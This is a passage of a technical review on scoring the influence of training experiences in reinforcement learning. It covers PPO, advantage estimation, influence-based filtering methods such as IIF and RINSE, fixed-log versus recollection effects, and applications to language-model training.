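The masks change the agent whose experiences are being scored. When Hiraoka and colleagues applied them directly to the parameters of ordinary networks, the agents learned less well, so the researchers switched to 20 small networks and added a step that rescales each layer's outputs. The scores describe this modified agent and, as Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge, may not hold for the original one. The method also cannot be applied to an agent that has already finished training.

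Any two groups' masks agree on about half of the 20 small networks, so reversing one group's mask also switches off about half of the small networks that trained on any other group. Among 300 groups there are 44,850 pairs, and by chance about 58 of them should have masks that agree on at least 17 of the 20 networks. Reversing either mask in such a pair removes most of what the agent learned from both groups, so their scores can't separate a harmful group from a harmless one.

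A group's influence can also spread from one half to the other. Suppose small network A trained on a group and small network B didn't. When the agent trains on another group whose mask leaves both on, it uses their combined output to compute the value they're trained to predict, so B learns from a number that A helped produce. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that reversing the mask removes a group's influence, but the proof assumes that the half trained on a group is affected almost entirely by that group. That can't be close to true when hundreds of groups share 20 small networks.

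Even if the masks perfectly removed an experience's effect on training, they would leave the data collected later unchanged. Suppose a robot takes its first good stride by luck, the agent learns from it, and the buffer fills with good strides. The half of the network that never trained on the first stride still learns from the later ones, so the first may get a score near zero even if the robot would never have walked without it. At best, the score estimates the fixed-log effect, which is the effect of leaving an experience out of training while the rest of the buffer stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* likewise classifies the method as one that holds the buffer fixed.

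Work since 2024 has addressed some of these problems, though mostly for other kinds of agent. *RL-IF* tracks influence across several rounds of training, but for agents that learn from fresh batches instead of a replay buffer. Irfan and colleagues propose using their exact replays to check estimated scores, which would supply the missing comparison for agents simple enough to store their values in a table.

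Deleting an experience along with its effect on later data is possible in principle. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, design an agent that can forget a user, leaving its output indistinguishable from that of an agent that never trained on that user's data. Forgetting takes an expected fraction $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the computation needed for retraining, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $\rho$ is a setting chosen in advance. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 4% for a million episodes and $\rho=0.01$. A smaller $\rho$ makes forgetting faster, but the upper bound on the reward lost during learning grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. The method works only for agents with a limited number of states and actions, so it can't yet replace the masks for a walking robot.

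## Scoring fresh experience within one policy update

An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it, then discards it and collects another. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and people now use it to train simulated robots and language models. Because the batch stays fixed within each round, ordinary training-point scores can apply there.

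### One round of PPO

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores the transitions in a rollout buffer. It also stores the probability that the policy gave each action, and a value network's estimate $V(s)$ of the return expected from each state.
2. For each action, the program computes an advantage estimate $\hat A$, which estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state.
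3. The program trains the policy on the buffer for several passes, in small batches. Actions with positive advantage estimates become more likely, and those with negative estimates become less likely.
4. The agent discards the buffer and starts the next round with the updated policy.

The advantage estimate starts from the surprise at each step, $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 5, the action earns a reward of 1, and the network predicts 6 from the next state. With $\gamma=1$, the action turned out 2 better than expected. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the surprises that follow an action and give later ones less weight:

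$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

With $\lambda=0$, the estimate depends on the value network for everything after the next state, so it has little noise but is biased wherever the network is wrong. With $\lambda=1$, it is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, so the network's errors about later states cancel, but the estimate includes the randomness of every later step. Values in between trade bias against noise, so some advantage estimates in any buffer will be wrong.

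Training on the same data repeatedly can change the policy far too much. PPO limits this with a clipped objective, which training tries to raise:

$$\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round, and the clip function limits it to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, making an action with a positive advantage estimate more likely no longer improves the objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as at the start. If the action has become less likely instead, the clip has no effect, and later batches can still correct the mistake. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.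 PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

### Scoring the records in a buffer

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, score each record in the rollout buffer by its contribution to one round's change in the policy. A record contains a transition's state, action and reward, along with the stored probability, value and advantage estimate. The agent collects no new data while it trains, so leaving out a record can't change the other records in that round. It can change what the agent collects in the next round, but the scores don't measure that effect.

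They use two target functions. One is $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, which serves to explain a particular behaviour. The other stands in for the expected return:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\right]$$

The stand-in for the return rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The return would be an awkward target because each new policy visits different states and the returns of individual attempts are very noisy. The stand-in needs no new experience because it is an average over the records already in the buffer.

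The score adapts TracIn, adding up products of gradients over the training steps that used the record:

$$\text{score}(z_i)=\sum_{j:\,z_i\in\text{batch }j}\nabla f(\theta_j)^\top\,\nabla L^{\text{PPO}}(z_i,\theta_j)$$

$L^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective that training raises, so a positive score means that training on the record also raised the target.

### A bad action with a good advantage estimate

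At the start of a round, $\rho$ is 1 for every record and clipping has no effect. Ignoring the value network's loss, the gradient for record $i$ is then $g_i=\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ is the average of these gradients, $\bar g$, so a record's score at this point is $g_i^\top\bar g$, which measures how well the record agrees with the buffer as a whole.

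Suppose an agent has one state, one parameter and two actions, "left" and "right", and starts with a 50% chance of each action. Raising the parameter makes "right" more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". The true advantage is 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". The fourth record's advantage estimate has the wrong sign.

| Record | Action | Advantage estimate | Gradient | Score |
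|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | Right | +1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | Left | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Left | +1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The average gradient is 0.25. Record 3 helps even though it shows a bad action, because its estimate is correct and training makes the action less likely. Record 4 gets a negative score. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the chance of going right from 50% to 56% with all four records, or to 62% if record 4 is left out.

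### What the most harmful records had in common

Hu and colleagues found the same kind of record at the bottom of the ranking in real training. In FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes, the records with the most negative scores included steps away from the goal with positive advantage estimates and steps towards it with negative ones. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only the area in front of it, they included moves away from the goal that had positive estimates.

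To check this in FrozenLake, they approximated each action's true advantage by averaging over many trajectories. The lowest-ranked records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were large. The product of the estimated and true advantages tended to fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

If filtering by score helped only by removing records with wrong advantage estimates, it would be simpler to look for those records directly. Hu and colleagues tried discarding the records whose estimates had the wrong sign and were furthest off. This worked about as well as filtering by score in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid it did worse than ordinary PPO. MiniGrid has many more states, so a buffer contains fewer repeat visits to each one, which may have made the approximate true advantages too noisy. Alternatively, the gradients may contain useful information beyond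 the error in the advantage.

They also tried prioritised replay's idea of training more often on records with large prediction errors. This nearly matched their method in FrozenLake but slowed learning in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. A fresh buffer of 2,048 records is much smaller and less varied than a replay buffer, so noise in the prediction errors may matter more.

### Three phases in learning one behaviour

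When the target is an action's log-probability, the scores can show which records shape a behaviour at different times. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle.

Early in training, the top records were those in which the car slowed down and the advantage estimate was positive, or the car did something else and the estimate was negative; the traffic situation hardly mattered. Later, more of the top records came from situations like the target, with the car close behind another. As learning neared its end, most scores were close to zero, and the top records had no clear pattern beyond the same link between action and advantage.

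To measure the change, they connected similar records in a graph and computed its roughness:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\left(I_i-I_j\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}$$

$I_i$ is record $i$'s score divided by the largest score in that round, and $w_{ij}$ is larger when records $i$ and $j$ are more similar. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. Roughness was high at first, fell sharply in the middle phase and stayed low. The same happened in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

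The early phase makes sense if the network initially responds to different states in much the same way, because what it learns about slowing down in one state then applies to all of them. The roughness figures are weaker evidence for the later phases. Dividing by the largest score means that one extreme record can push all the other scores towards zero, which lowers the roughness even without clustering.

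### Training again without the harmful records

Hu and colleagues also tested the scores directly. In each round separately, they removed the records with negative scores for $f^{\text{return}}$ and trained the policy from the start of the round on the rest. They compared the resulting policy's return with that of the policy trained on the full buffer. Across four environments and three random seeds, removing these records mostly raised the return, while removing a similar number at random mostly lowered it.

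Their algorithm, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), does this in every round:

1. Collect a rollout buffer with the current policy.
2. Score every record using only the parameters from the start of the round.
3. Discard a chosen share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. Train on the remaining records with PPO, then repeat with the new policy.

Scoring only at the start avoids an extra training run, but the score can't reflect clipping, which has no effect until the policy has changed. A method from In-Run Data Shapley computes the gradient products efficiently, so scoring took at most about a quarter of a second per round, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for ordinary training.

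In six environments, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same returns. It matched standard PPO's best return in 29% to 72% less time, and its final returns were higher in almost every environment. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gains didn't come from using less data.

These figures are somewhat favourable to IIF, because Hu and colleagues tried discarding different fractions of the records and reported results for the best fraction in each environment. That choice matters less for the general conclusion, since IIF beat standard PPO with almost every fraction they tried.

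### Detoxifying a language model

They also used IIF to make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, produce less toxic text. In each round, the model continued 256 short prompts, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the main reward. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original version.

Here a record is a prompt with its whole continuation. Hu and colleagues changed the target to the log-probability of the continuation multiplied by the advantage estimate at its last token, which emphasises the classifier's output. The change made a large difference, since with the original target the model improved faster at first but ended up no better than with standard PPO.

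IIF discarded about half of the continuations in each round. Scoring added about 2 seconds, but training time fell from 86 seconds to 40, so the whole round took about half as long. IIF also matched standard PPO in a third as many rounds, and so in about a sixth of the time. It reached its own, better final level in about a quarter of the time standard PPO took, the fourfold saving that Hu and colleagues report. Toxicity also fell on different prompts, as measured by a different classifier, so the model hadn't merely learned to get high scores from the classifier used for its reward.

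### How many negative records to discard

If a negative score means that a record is harmful, that is a reason to discard every record with a negative score. The table gives the average reduction in rounds needed to match standard PPO at a range of returns.

| Share of negative records discarded | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
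| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Discarding all of them was clearly worse in LunarLander, made little difference in FrozenLake and Acrobot, and was the fastest option in MiniGrid by this measure. However, Hu and colleagues report that it also made training less stable and lowered final returns. They suggest that simple environments produce many redundant records, while in more complex ones heavy filtering removes records that are still somewhat useful.

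They think the likely cause is that the effects of removing individual records don't simply add up, the problem Hu and colleagues studied in *Most Influential Subset Selection*.

A correct record can also get a negative score because it is unusual. Suppose the agent with one parameter faces two kinds of state that it can't tell apart. Three records show it correctly going right in the common kind, and one shows it correctly going left in the rare kind. If all four advantage estimates are +1, the gradients are the same as in the earlier table, and the correct record from the rare state scores −0.125, the same as the misleading one. A larger network can partly separate the two kinds of state, but the problem remains to the extent that they share parameters. Discarding only the records with the most negative scores limits how many correct records are lost this way.

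### Can a noisy buffer judge its own records?

The target $f^{\text{return}}$ uses the same advantage estimates that the scores are supposed to check. In supervised learning, by contrast, the target usually comes from separate test data with trusted labels.

Hu and colleagues reply that individual estimates may be wrong, but the average over the buffer is fairly reliable. They point out that the target closely matches the PPO objective, so if training on the buffer improves the policy, the target must point in roughly the right direction. Filtering then removes the records that work against that improvement. In their conference slides, they describe the target's gradient as "a single aggregated gradient that measures progress".

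This is a reasonable defence when the errors are independent, because they tend to cancel. It is weaker when the value network is wrong about a whole group of states, because those errors may all have the same sign. Suppose that in the example with four records, both "left" records had estimates of +3. The average gradient would be −0.5, the two correct "right" records would score −0.25 each, and the two misleading "left" records would score +0.75 each. Ordinary PPO would already make "right" less likely, and filtering would discard the correct records and triple the mistaken step.

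Something like this may have happened in the driving task. In one round where standard PPO made the policy worse, removing the negative records gave an even lower return. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can be unreliable in such rounds, but argue that filtering still helps over a full run as long as PPO is generally improving the policy. Their results support this, though it also means the method helps least when training is going wrong.

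The target can instead come from outside the buffer. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) train language models to reason, and their target is a separate set of worked answers that people prefer. An episode gets a positive score if training on it would make those answers more likely. This target doesn't depend on the buffer's advantage estimates, although each episode's own gradient still does. Shu and colleagues discard every episode with a negative score and do better than standard PPO in most of their comparisons, so partial filtering isn't always necessary. But the method needs good examples to start with, which may not exist for a robot learning a new task.

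### What would have happened without a record

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't estimate a well-defined difference between training with a record and training without it. This is partly because TracIn leaves out how later steps change the effect of an update, but they consider it a larger problem that a changed policy collects different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* therefore treats such scores as stand-ins for the effect on a nearby checkpoint or over a short period. *RL-IF* found that TracIn scores only weakly predicted the results of retraining over two rounds.

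The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, which was the optimiser in five of the six environments, but the simulated walking robot and the language model used Adam. Filtering helped both, so the scores were good enough to pick out records worth removing. The single-round tests also support using the scores for this purpose, but they measured the effect of removing many records together and didn't check individual scores.

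## Effects on later rounds and on the data an agent collects

A record can still affect an agent after the round that used it, because its change to the parameters carries through later updates and the changed policy collects different data. The fixed-log effect and the recollection effect are both the change in the target when the agent has an experience but skips its update. The fixed-log effect keeps the later data as recorded, while the recollection effect lets the agent collect its own later data. The two effects are the same for a classifier, because its parameters don't affect which photographs come next.

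### Two rounds with two levers

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* compares the effects in a bandit, a problem named after slot machines in which an agent repeatedly picks a lever and may get a payout. Suppose lever A always pays 1, and lever B pays 1 with a probability of 99% and otherwise nothing. The agent picks A with probability $p$, and a payout makes the lever that paid more likely:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\begin{cases}\eta r/p & \text{if it picked A}\\ -\eta r/(1-p) & \text{if it picked B}\end{cases}$$

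Here $r$ is the payout and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The division makes up for how rarely the agent tries an unlikely lever, so a win from a lever it picks 25% of the time counts twice as much as a win from one it picks 50% of the time.

The agent starts with $p$ at 25%. In the first round it picks A and wins, and an update with a learning rate of $(\ln 3)/4\approx 0.275$ raises $p$ to exactly 50%. The second round has a learning rate of 2. The target is the final probability of A.

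| Second round | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final $p$ with the first update | Final $p$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | 25% | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B pays | 49.5% | 74.25% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B doesn't pay | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Average | | | 0.502 | 0.268 |

The fixed-log effect compares the last two columns within one row. If A gave a reward in the second round, the effect is 0.982 − 0.999 = −0.017. The average over the rows, weighted by the original agent's probability of each, is about −0.01, so the first win appears to have made A slightly less likely. For the recollection effect, the agent that skipped the update plays its own second round and picks A half as often. The effect is the difference between the two averages in the last row, +0.234.

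The negative sign comes from the division by probability. An agent that skipped the first update still has $p$ at 25%, so if the log records a pick of A and a win, dividing by this smaller probability makes its update much larger. The recollection effect is positive because the agent settles almost permanently on whichever lever wins in the second round, and the first win doubles the chance that this lever is A.

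The main text of the paper explains the reversal differently, with an agent that picks the worse lever, gets nothing, and so learns to try the better one, which a fixed log can't show. But the update multiplies by $r$, so a payout of zero changes nothing and both effects would be exactly zero. The theorem is correct, though it doesn't describe an agent correcting its mistakes, because the proof in the appendix starts from a win on the better lever, as in the table. The proof works for any second learning rate above 1, as long as B pays often enough.

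The example is also a fairly special case. From this starting point, the average fixed-log effect of a slight change to the first update can be negative only if B pays more than about 83% of the time. The levers in the table have such similar average payouts that the change of 0.234 in $p$ changes the expected payout by only 0.002. If each win added a fixed amount to the log-odds of the lever that paid, the fixed-log effect would be positive in every row.

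Changing the update rule can reverse which kinds of trajectories get high values, even without new data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control*, estimated Shapley values for 50 recorded trajectories of a simple control problem. With a basic policy-gradient method, trajectories that revealed more about the system tended to have lower values (correlation −0.38). They argue that the less informative trajectories gave noisier gradients, which helped the agent escape from a poor region. When they rescaled the states to even out this noise, the correlation became +0.29. A change of sign therefore doesn't show that data collection matters unless the update rule stayed the same.

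### What a fixed log can't reveal

The lever example has only three possible second rounds. In general, write $Q(c)$ for the probability of a continuation $c$, meaning everything that happens after the experience, and $F(c)$ for the target at the end of it. The expected target is the sum of $Q(c)F(c)$. If the experience's update gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, both factors change, and the product rule gives

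$$\text{recollection effect}=\underbrace{\sum_c Q(c)\,\frac{dF(c)}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{expected fixed-log effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_c \frac{dQ(c)}{d\epsilon}\,F(c)}_{\text{shift in future data}}$$

For a slight change in the weight of the first win, the lever example gives −0.0179 + 0.2634 = 0.2455. The shift term is zero if the changed agent would collect the same data, or if every continuation would lead to the same result.

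*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that it is impossible in general to recover the shift term from fixed logs, even for someone who knows the probability of every continuation and the fixed-log effect on each one. The proof uses an agent with one parameter $\theta$, which is 0 after a normal first update and −1 if the agent skips it. The outcome of the second round is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ describes how the environment reacts to the agent. The target is this outcome.

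After a normal update, the chance of a 1 is 50%, whatever $\gamma$ is. On a fixed log, skipping the update has no effect because the outcome is already recorded. But an agent that skips the update and keeps acting has a 2% chance of a 1 if $\gamma=4$, and a 98% chance if $\gamma=-4$. The recollection effects are therefore +0.48 and −0.48, even though the two environments produce identical logs and identical fixed-log effects. Nobody could tell the environments apart from recordings of the original agent, however many there were, because they differ only when a different agent acts.

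The problem goes away if the agent affects the future only through its actions, and we know the probability of each action. Each recorded continuation then gets the weight

$$\prod_s\frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

where $x_s$ is the situation at step $s$ and $a_s$ is the recorded action. In the lever example, the changed agent picks A with probability 25% instead of 50%, so continuations with A get a weight of 0.5 and those with B a weight of 1.5. Applying these weights to the original agent's logs gives the 0.268 in the table without any new data. The method also requires a known update rule, and the original agent must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the changed agent could.

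An ordinary simulator meets the main condition because the next state depends on the current state and action, not on the agent's parameters. The impossibility result is therefore no obstacle for a simulated robot, but noise is. If there are two equally likely actions at each of 1,000 steps, and the changed agent is 10% more likely to take one and 10% less likely to take the other, the weights multiply across steps. An estimate would then need roughly 21,000 times as many recorded runs as a plain average for similar precision, and someone explaining a finished agent usually has only one run.

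The shift term also shrinks when the agent learns slowly. For a two-lever bandit in which both levers keep a probability of at least $c$, the gap between the recollection effect and the expected fixed-log effect of an experience in round $t$ of $T$ is at most

$$\frac{L_F\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\;\eta_t\sum_{u>t}\eta_u$$

where $L_F$ is the steepest rate at which the target changes with the policy. Halving every learning rate cuts this limit to a quarter, while the fixed-log effect itself typically falls only by about half. For small enough steps, the fixed-log effect is therefore a good approximation. But an agent that learns half as fast may need twice as many rounds, and doubling the remaining rounds brings the limit back to where it was. The example with opposite signs lies outside this regime, because the proof requires learning rates of at most $c/(1-c)$, which is always below 1.

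### Carrying a change across rounds

*RL-IF* estimates recollection effects for neural networks trained with PPO. It tracks $\delta$, the difference in parameters between the run without a record's update and the run with it. Until the round ends, both runs use the same data, so each step multiplies $\delta$ by $I-\eta H$, as in Hara and colleagues' method for classifiers.

From the next round on, the runs also collect different data. The average step now depends on the parameters being trained and on the parameters that collected the buffer, which are those from the start of the round. Differentiating with respect to both gives, for step $j$ of a later round,

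$$\delta_j=A_j\,\delta_{j-1}+B_j\,\delta_0$$

$$A_j=I-\eta H_j,\qquad B_j=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\in\text{batch}}\nabla L(x,\theta_{j-1})\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_0)^\top$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the difference at the start of the round, $b$ is the batch size and $P(x\mid\theta_0)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$. The optimisation term is $A_j$ and the sampling term is $B_j$. The product $\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_0)^\top\delta_0$ is the relative change in the probability of collecting $x$. If the changed policy would collect a record 3% more often, the sampling term adds 3% of that record's update.

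At the end of the last round, the record's score is $-\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\delta_T$, where $f$ is a proxy for the expected return, computed from data the final policy collected. As in Hara and colleagues' method, one backward pass scores every record.

In practice, *RL-IF* replaces $P(x\mid\theta_0)$ with the probability of the recorded action in its state, which leaves out the probability of reaching that state. Suppose an early turn decides which of two rooms a robot explores. An agent changed to turn left more often would collect more records from the left room, but the formula adjusts only the record of the turn. Even the version with both terms therefore misses part of the shift in future data.

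### Measuring the sampling term

*RL-IF* ran its two-round LDS test on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. On FrozenLake, it removed single records and measured the ordinary correlation between scores and effects. In both tests, each changed agent collected its own data for the second round.

| Score | Ant (LDS) | HalfCheetah (LDS) | FrozenLake (single records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
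| Optimisation term only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| Both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

Adding the sampling term made almost no difference for the two robots, but it raised the correlation by 0.23 on FrozenLake. Without it, the new method did no better than TracIn on FrozenLake. The FrozenLake figures for TracIn and the optimisation term have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ordering there could be due to chance.

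A theorem in the same paper limits how far the sampling term can change the result. After $H$ further rounds, the gap is at most $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$ times an upper limit on the optimisation effect. The number $\alpha$ grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the policy to its parameters. After 100 rounds, the gap is at most 6% of that limit with $\alpha=0.01$, but could be 15 times the limit with $\alpha=0.5$.

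This support is limited because the comparison is with the largest possible optimisation effect, so a record whose own score is close to zero could still change sign. The theorem also assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the experience. It requires the product of the learning rate, the number of steps in the first later round and the sharpest curvature to be less than 1. For Ant, the measured curvature is about 2,400, the learning rate is 0.0001 and each round has at least 20 steps, so the product is at least 4.8. The theorem therefore can't explain why the sampling term was so small for Ant.

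To judge when the sampling term matters, the researchers suggest multiplying the learning rate by the policy's sensitivity and dividing by the curvature. This ratio is about 18,000 times as large for FrozenLake as for Ant, which fits the results in the table. But the ratio falls as curvature increases, while the theorem's limit rises. The diagnostic is therefore an empirical pattern from three tasks, and the researchers leave open when the sampling term becomes dominant.

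The evidence that looking beyond one round matters is better. In LunarLander, two records that steadied the spacecraft looked harmful when scored within their own round but helped later. Scores limited to one round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. The researchers also tracked the effects of single records over one to five rounds. TracIn matched retraining well for one round and then failed, while the new scores lost accuracy only slowly. Because the later data stayed fixed, this test supports the optimisation term but provides no information about the sampling term.

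### Filtering several rounds at once

*RL-IF* also uses its scores to filter training data, with a procedure called RINSE:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record from these rounds by its effect on the policy at the end of them, using only the optimisation term.
3. Discard some of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
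4. Go back to the policy from before the first of these rounds, and train it again on the remaining recorded data.
5. Continue from the resulting policy with another set of rounds.

The retraining step reuses the recorded buffers instead of collecting new ones. Within each set of rounds, the fixed-log effect is therefore the right one for RINSE to use, and the filter could work well even if the sampling effect were large.

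The table compares RINSE with IIF, which filters one round at a time. The figures are percentages of what standard PPO needed to reach the same returns, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
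| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

The paper reports that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average, although the figures in the table give about 44%. The time savings are smaller because scoring and retraining make each round 62% to 128% longer. Both IIF and RINSE were slower than standard PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, whereas IIF had saved time on every task in Hu and colleagues' tests. This paper's tests replaced PPO's clipping with a penalty for changing the policy, and set that penalty to zero on FrozenLake, which may partly explain the difference.

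RINSE also reached the highest peak return on every task. The gain was largest on Ant, where the peak averaged 1,643 compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for standard PPO, but it varied a lot between seeds. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the benefit of scoring over more rounds levelled off at around five. Going up to ten sometimes made the selection slightly worse, by which point the recorded data no longer suit the policy that trains on them.

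The researchers repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment on making GPT-Neo less toxic, but scored two rounds together. RINSE reached the same levels of toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At equal toxicity, its text was no less fluent or varied than standard training's. The comparison with IIF is probably too favourable to RINSE, because both methods used a discard setting of 10%, whereas Hu and colleagues' version of IIF had saved much of its time by discarding about half of the continuations.

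### Two rounds and a whole run

The mathematics of the two papers is compatible, although one finds that the sampling term hardly matters and the other that it can decide the sign. In both, the sampling term grows relative to the fixed-log effect as more learning follows the experience. In the lever example, a single later step almost determines which lever the agent will choose. The tests on Ant and HalfCheetah had only one later round, so only records from the first of the two rounds could change later data. The filtering experiments on these robots ran for 500 rounds.

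So the sampling term should be small over a few rounds of cautious updates, but it could be large over a whole run, as the agent goes from random to skilled behaviour. An optimisation-only score seems good enough for choosing which records to drop in the next few rounds. It is poor evidence for a claim about the rest of the run, such as "the robot learned to walk because of this early stride".

A noisy estimate could also make a useful term look useless. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, studied a similar term in a different problem, where a program tunes settings such as an agent's learning rate by differentiating through its updates. Most algorithms leave the term out. Including it led to better settings but made the estimates noisier, and larger batches of experience for the agent made the noise worse. Noise is probably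 not the explanation for Ant and HalfCheetah, because a large, noisy term would have changed the LDS by more than 0.001. It seems more likely that the computed term was tiny and that any large effect would come from the omitted part, the change in which states the agent visits.

Older experiments show that training on a fixed log can give very different results from training on data the agent collects itself. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent played, and the other trained on the same batches in the same order without choosing any actions during training. The passive agent generally learned less well. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

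In a stricter version, Ostrovski and colleagues split one trained agent into two identical copies, froze one, and trained the other on the data the frozen copy collected. The second copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. They attribute this to the data containing few examples of actions the frozen copy avoids, which leaves the second copy overrating some of these actions and unable to correct its estimates by trying them. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing estimated values, so it may suffer less. Still, a long replay of a fixed log could damage an agent for reasons unrelated to the experience that was left out.

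An experiment could settle the dispute by splitting an agent in the same way. After an early round, researchers would copy a PPO agent, then train one copy on the full buffer and each of the others on the buffer minus a chosen group of records. Each reduced copy would then continue twice, once collecting its own data and once training on the buffers that the full copy went on to collect. The difference between the two results is the sampling effect, measured without a formula. Another copy, trained on those same buffers with no records removed but a different random seed, would show how much harm passive training alone causes.

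One could also let a reduced copy's changed policy collect the data for some number of rounds, then switch to the full copy's policy. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* defines these intermediate effects and shows that their endpoints are exactly the expected fixed-log effect and the effect under full recollection. Measuring them would show how many rounds of changed data a score must account for.

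FrozenLake would be a sensible first test because the sampling term appeared to matter there and a full run lasts only 50 rounds. Running both continuations with 100 groups of records and 32 repeats, as in the earlier LDS tests, would take about 17 days on one machine at the published speed of 4.6 seconds per round. If the two continuations still agree after 50 rounds, optimisation-only scores are safe to use for whole runs on this task. If they diverge as the agent learns, and some groups change from helpful to harmful by more than the noise between seeds, then scores for whole runs need a sampling term that includes the effect on which states the agent visits.

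## Scoring data in reinforcement learning of language models

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model samples one or more answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a reward. For open-ended requests, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For maths and code, a program can check the answer. An experience is therefore a prompt, a sampled answer and a reward. IIF and RINSE scored experiences like these to make a model less toxic, and other methods now use similar scores to make models better at reasoning, or more helpful and harmless.

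### Prompts and answers

Developers fix the list of prompts before training starts, but the model writes its own answers, which change as it learns. A maths problem may come up once in every pass through the list and get eight new answers each time. To measure the problem's leave-one-out effect, one would remove it from the list and train again, as with a photograph in an image dataset, except that the changed model would also answer the other problems differently. Removing a single answer means undoing its effect on one particular run. The model may never write that answer again, so the answer's score can help to filter a batch or explain that run, but only a prompt's score can help to choose data for another run.

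Answers to the same prompt can also depend on one another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant of PPO, has no value network. It samples $G$ answers to each prompt and computes their advantages by comparing their rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one of four answers to a prompt is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Without the correct answer, the other three rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. A score that treats the other advantages as fixed does not account for this change, which is why Shu and colleagues built their method on PPO instead.

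With GRPO, a prompt's score also depends on its difficulty. If a share $\alpha$ of the answers is correct, and we ignore clipping, the prompt's gradient is

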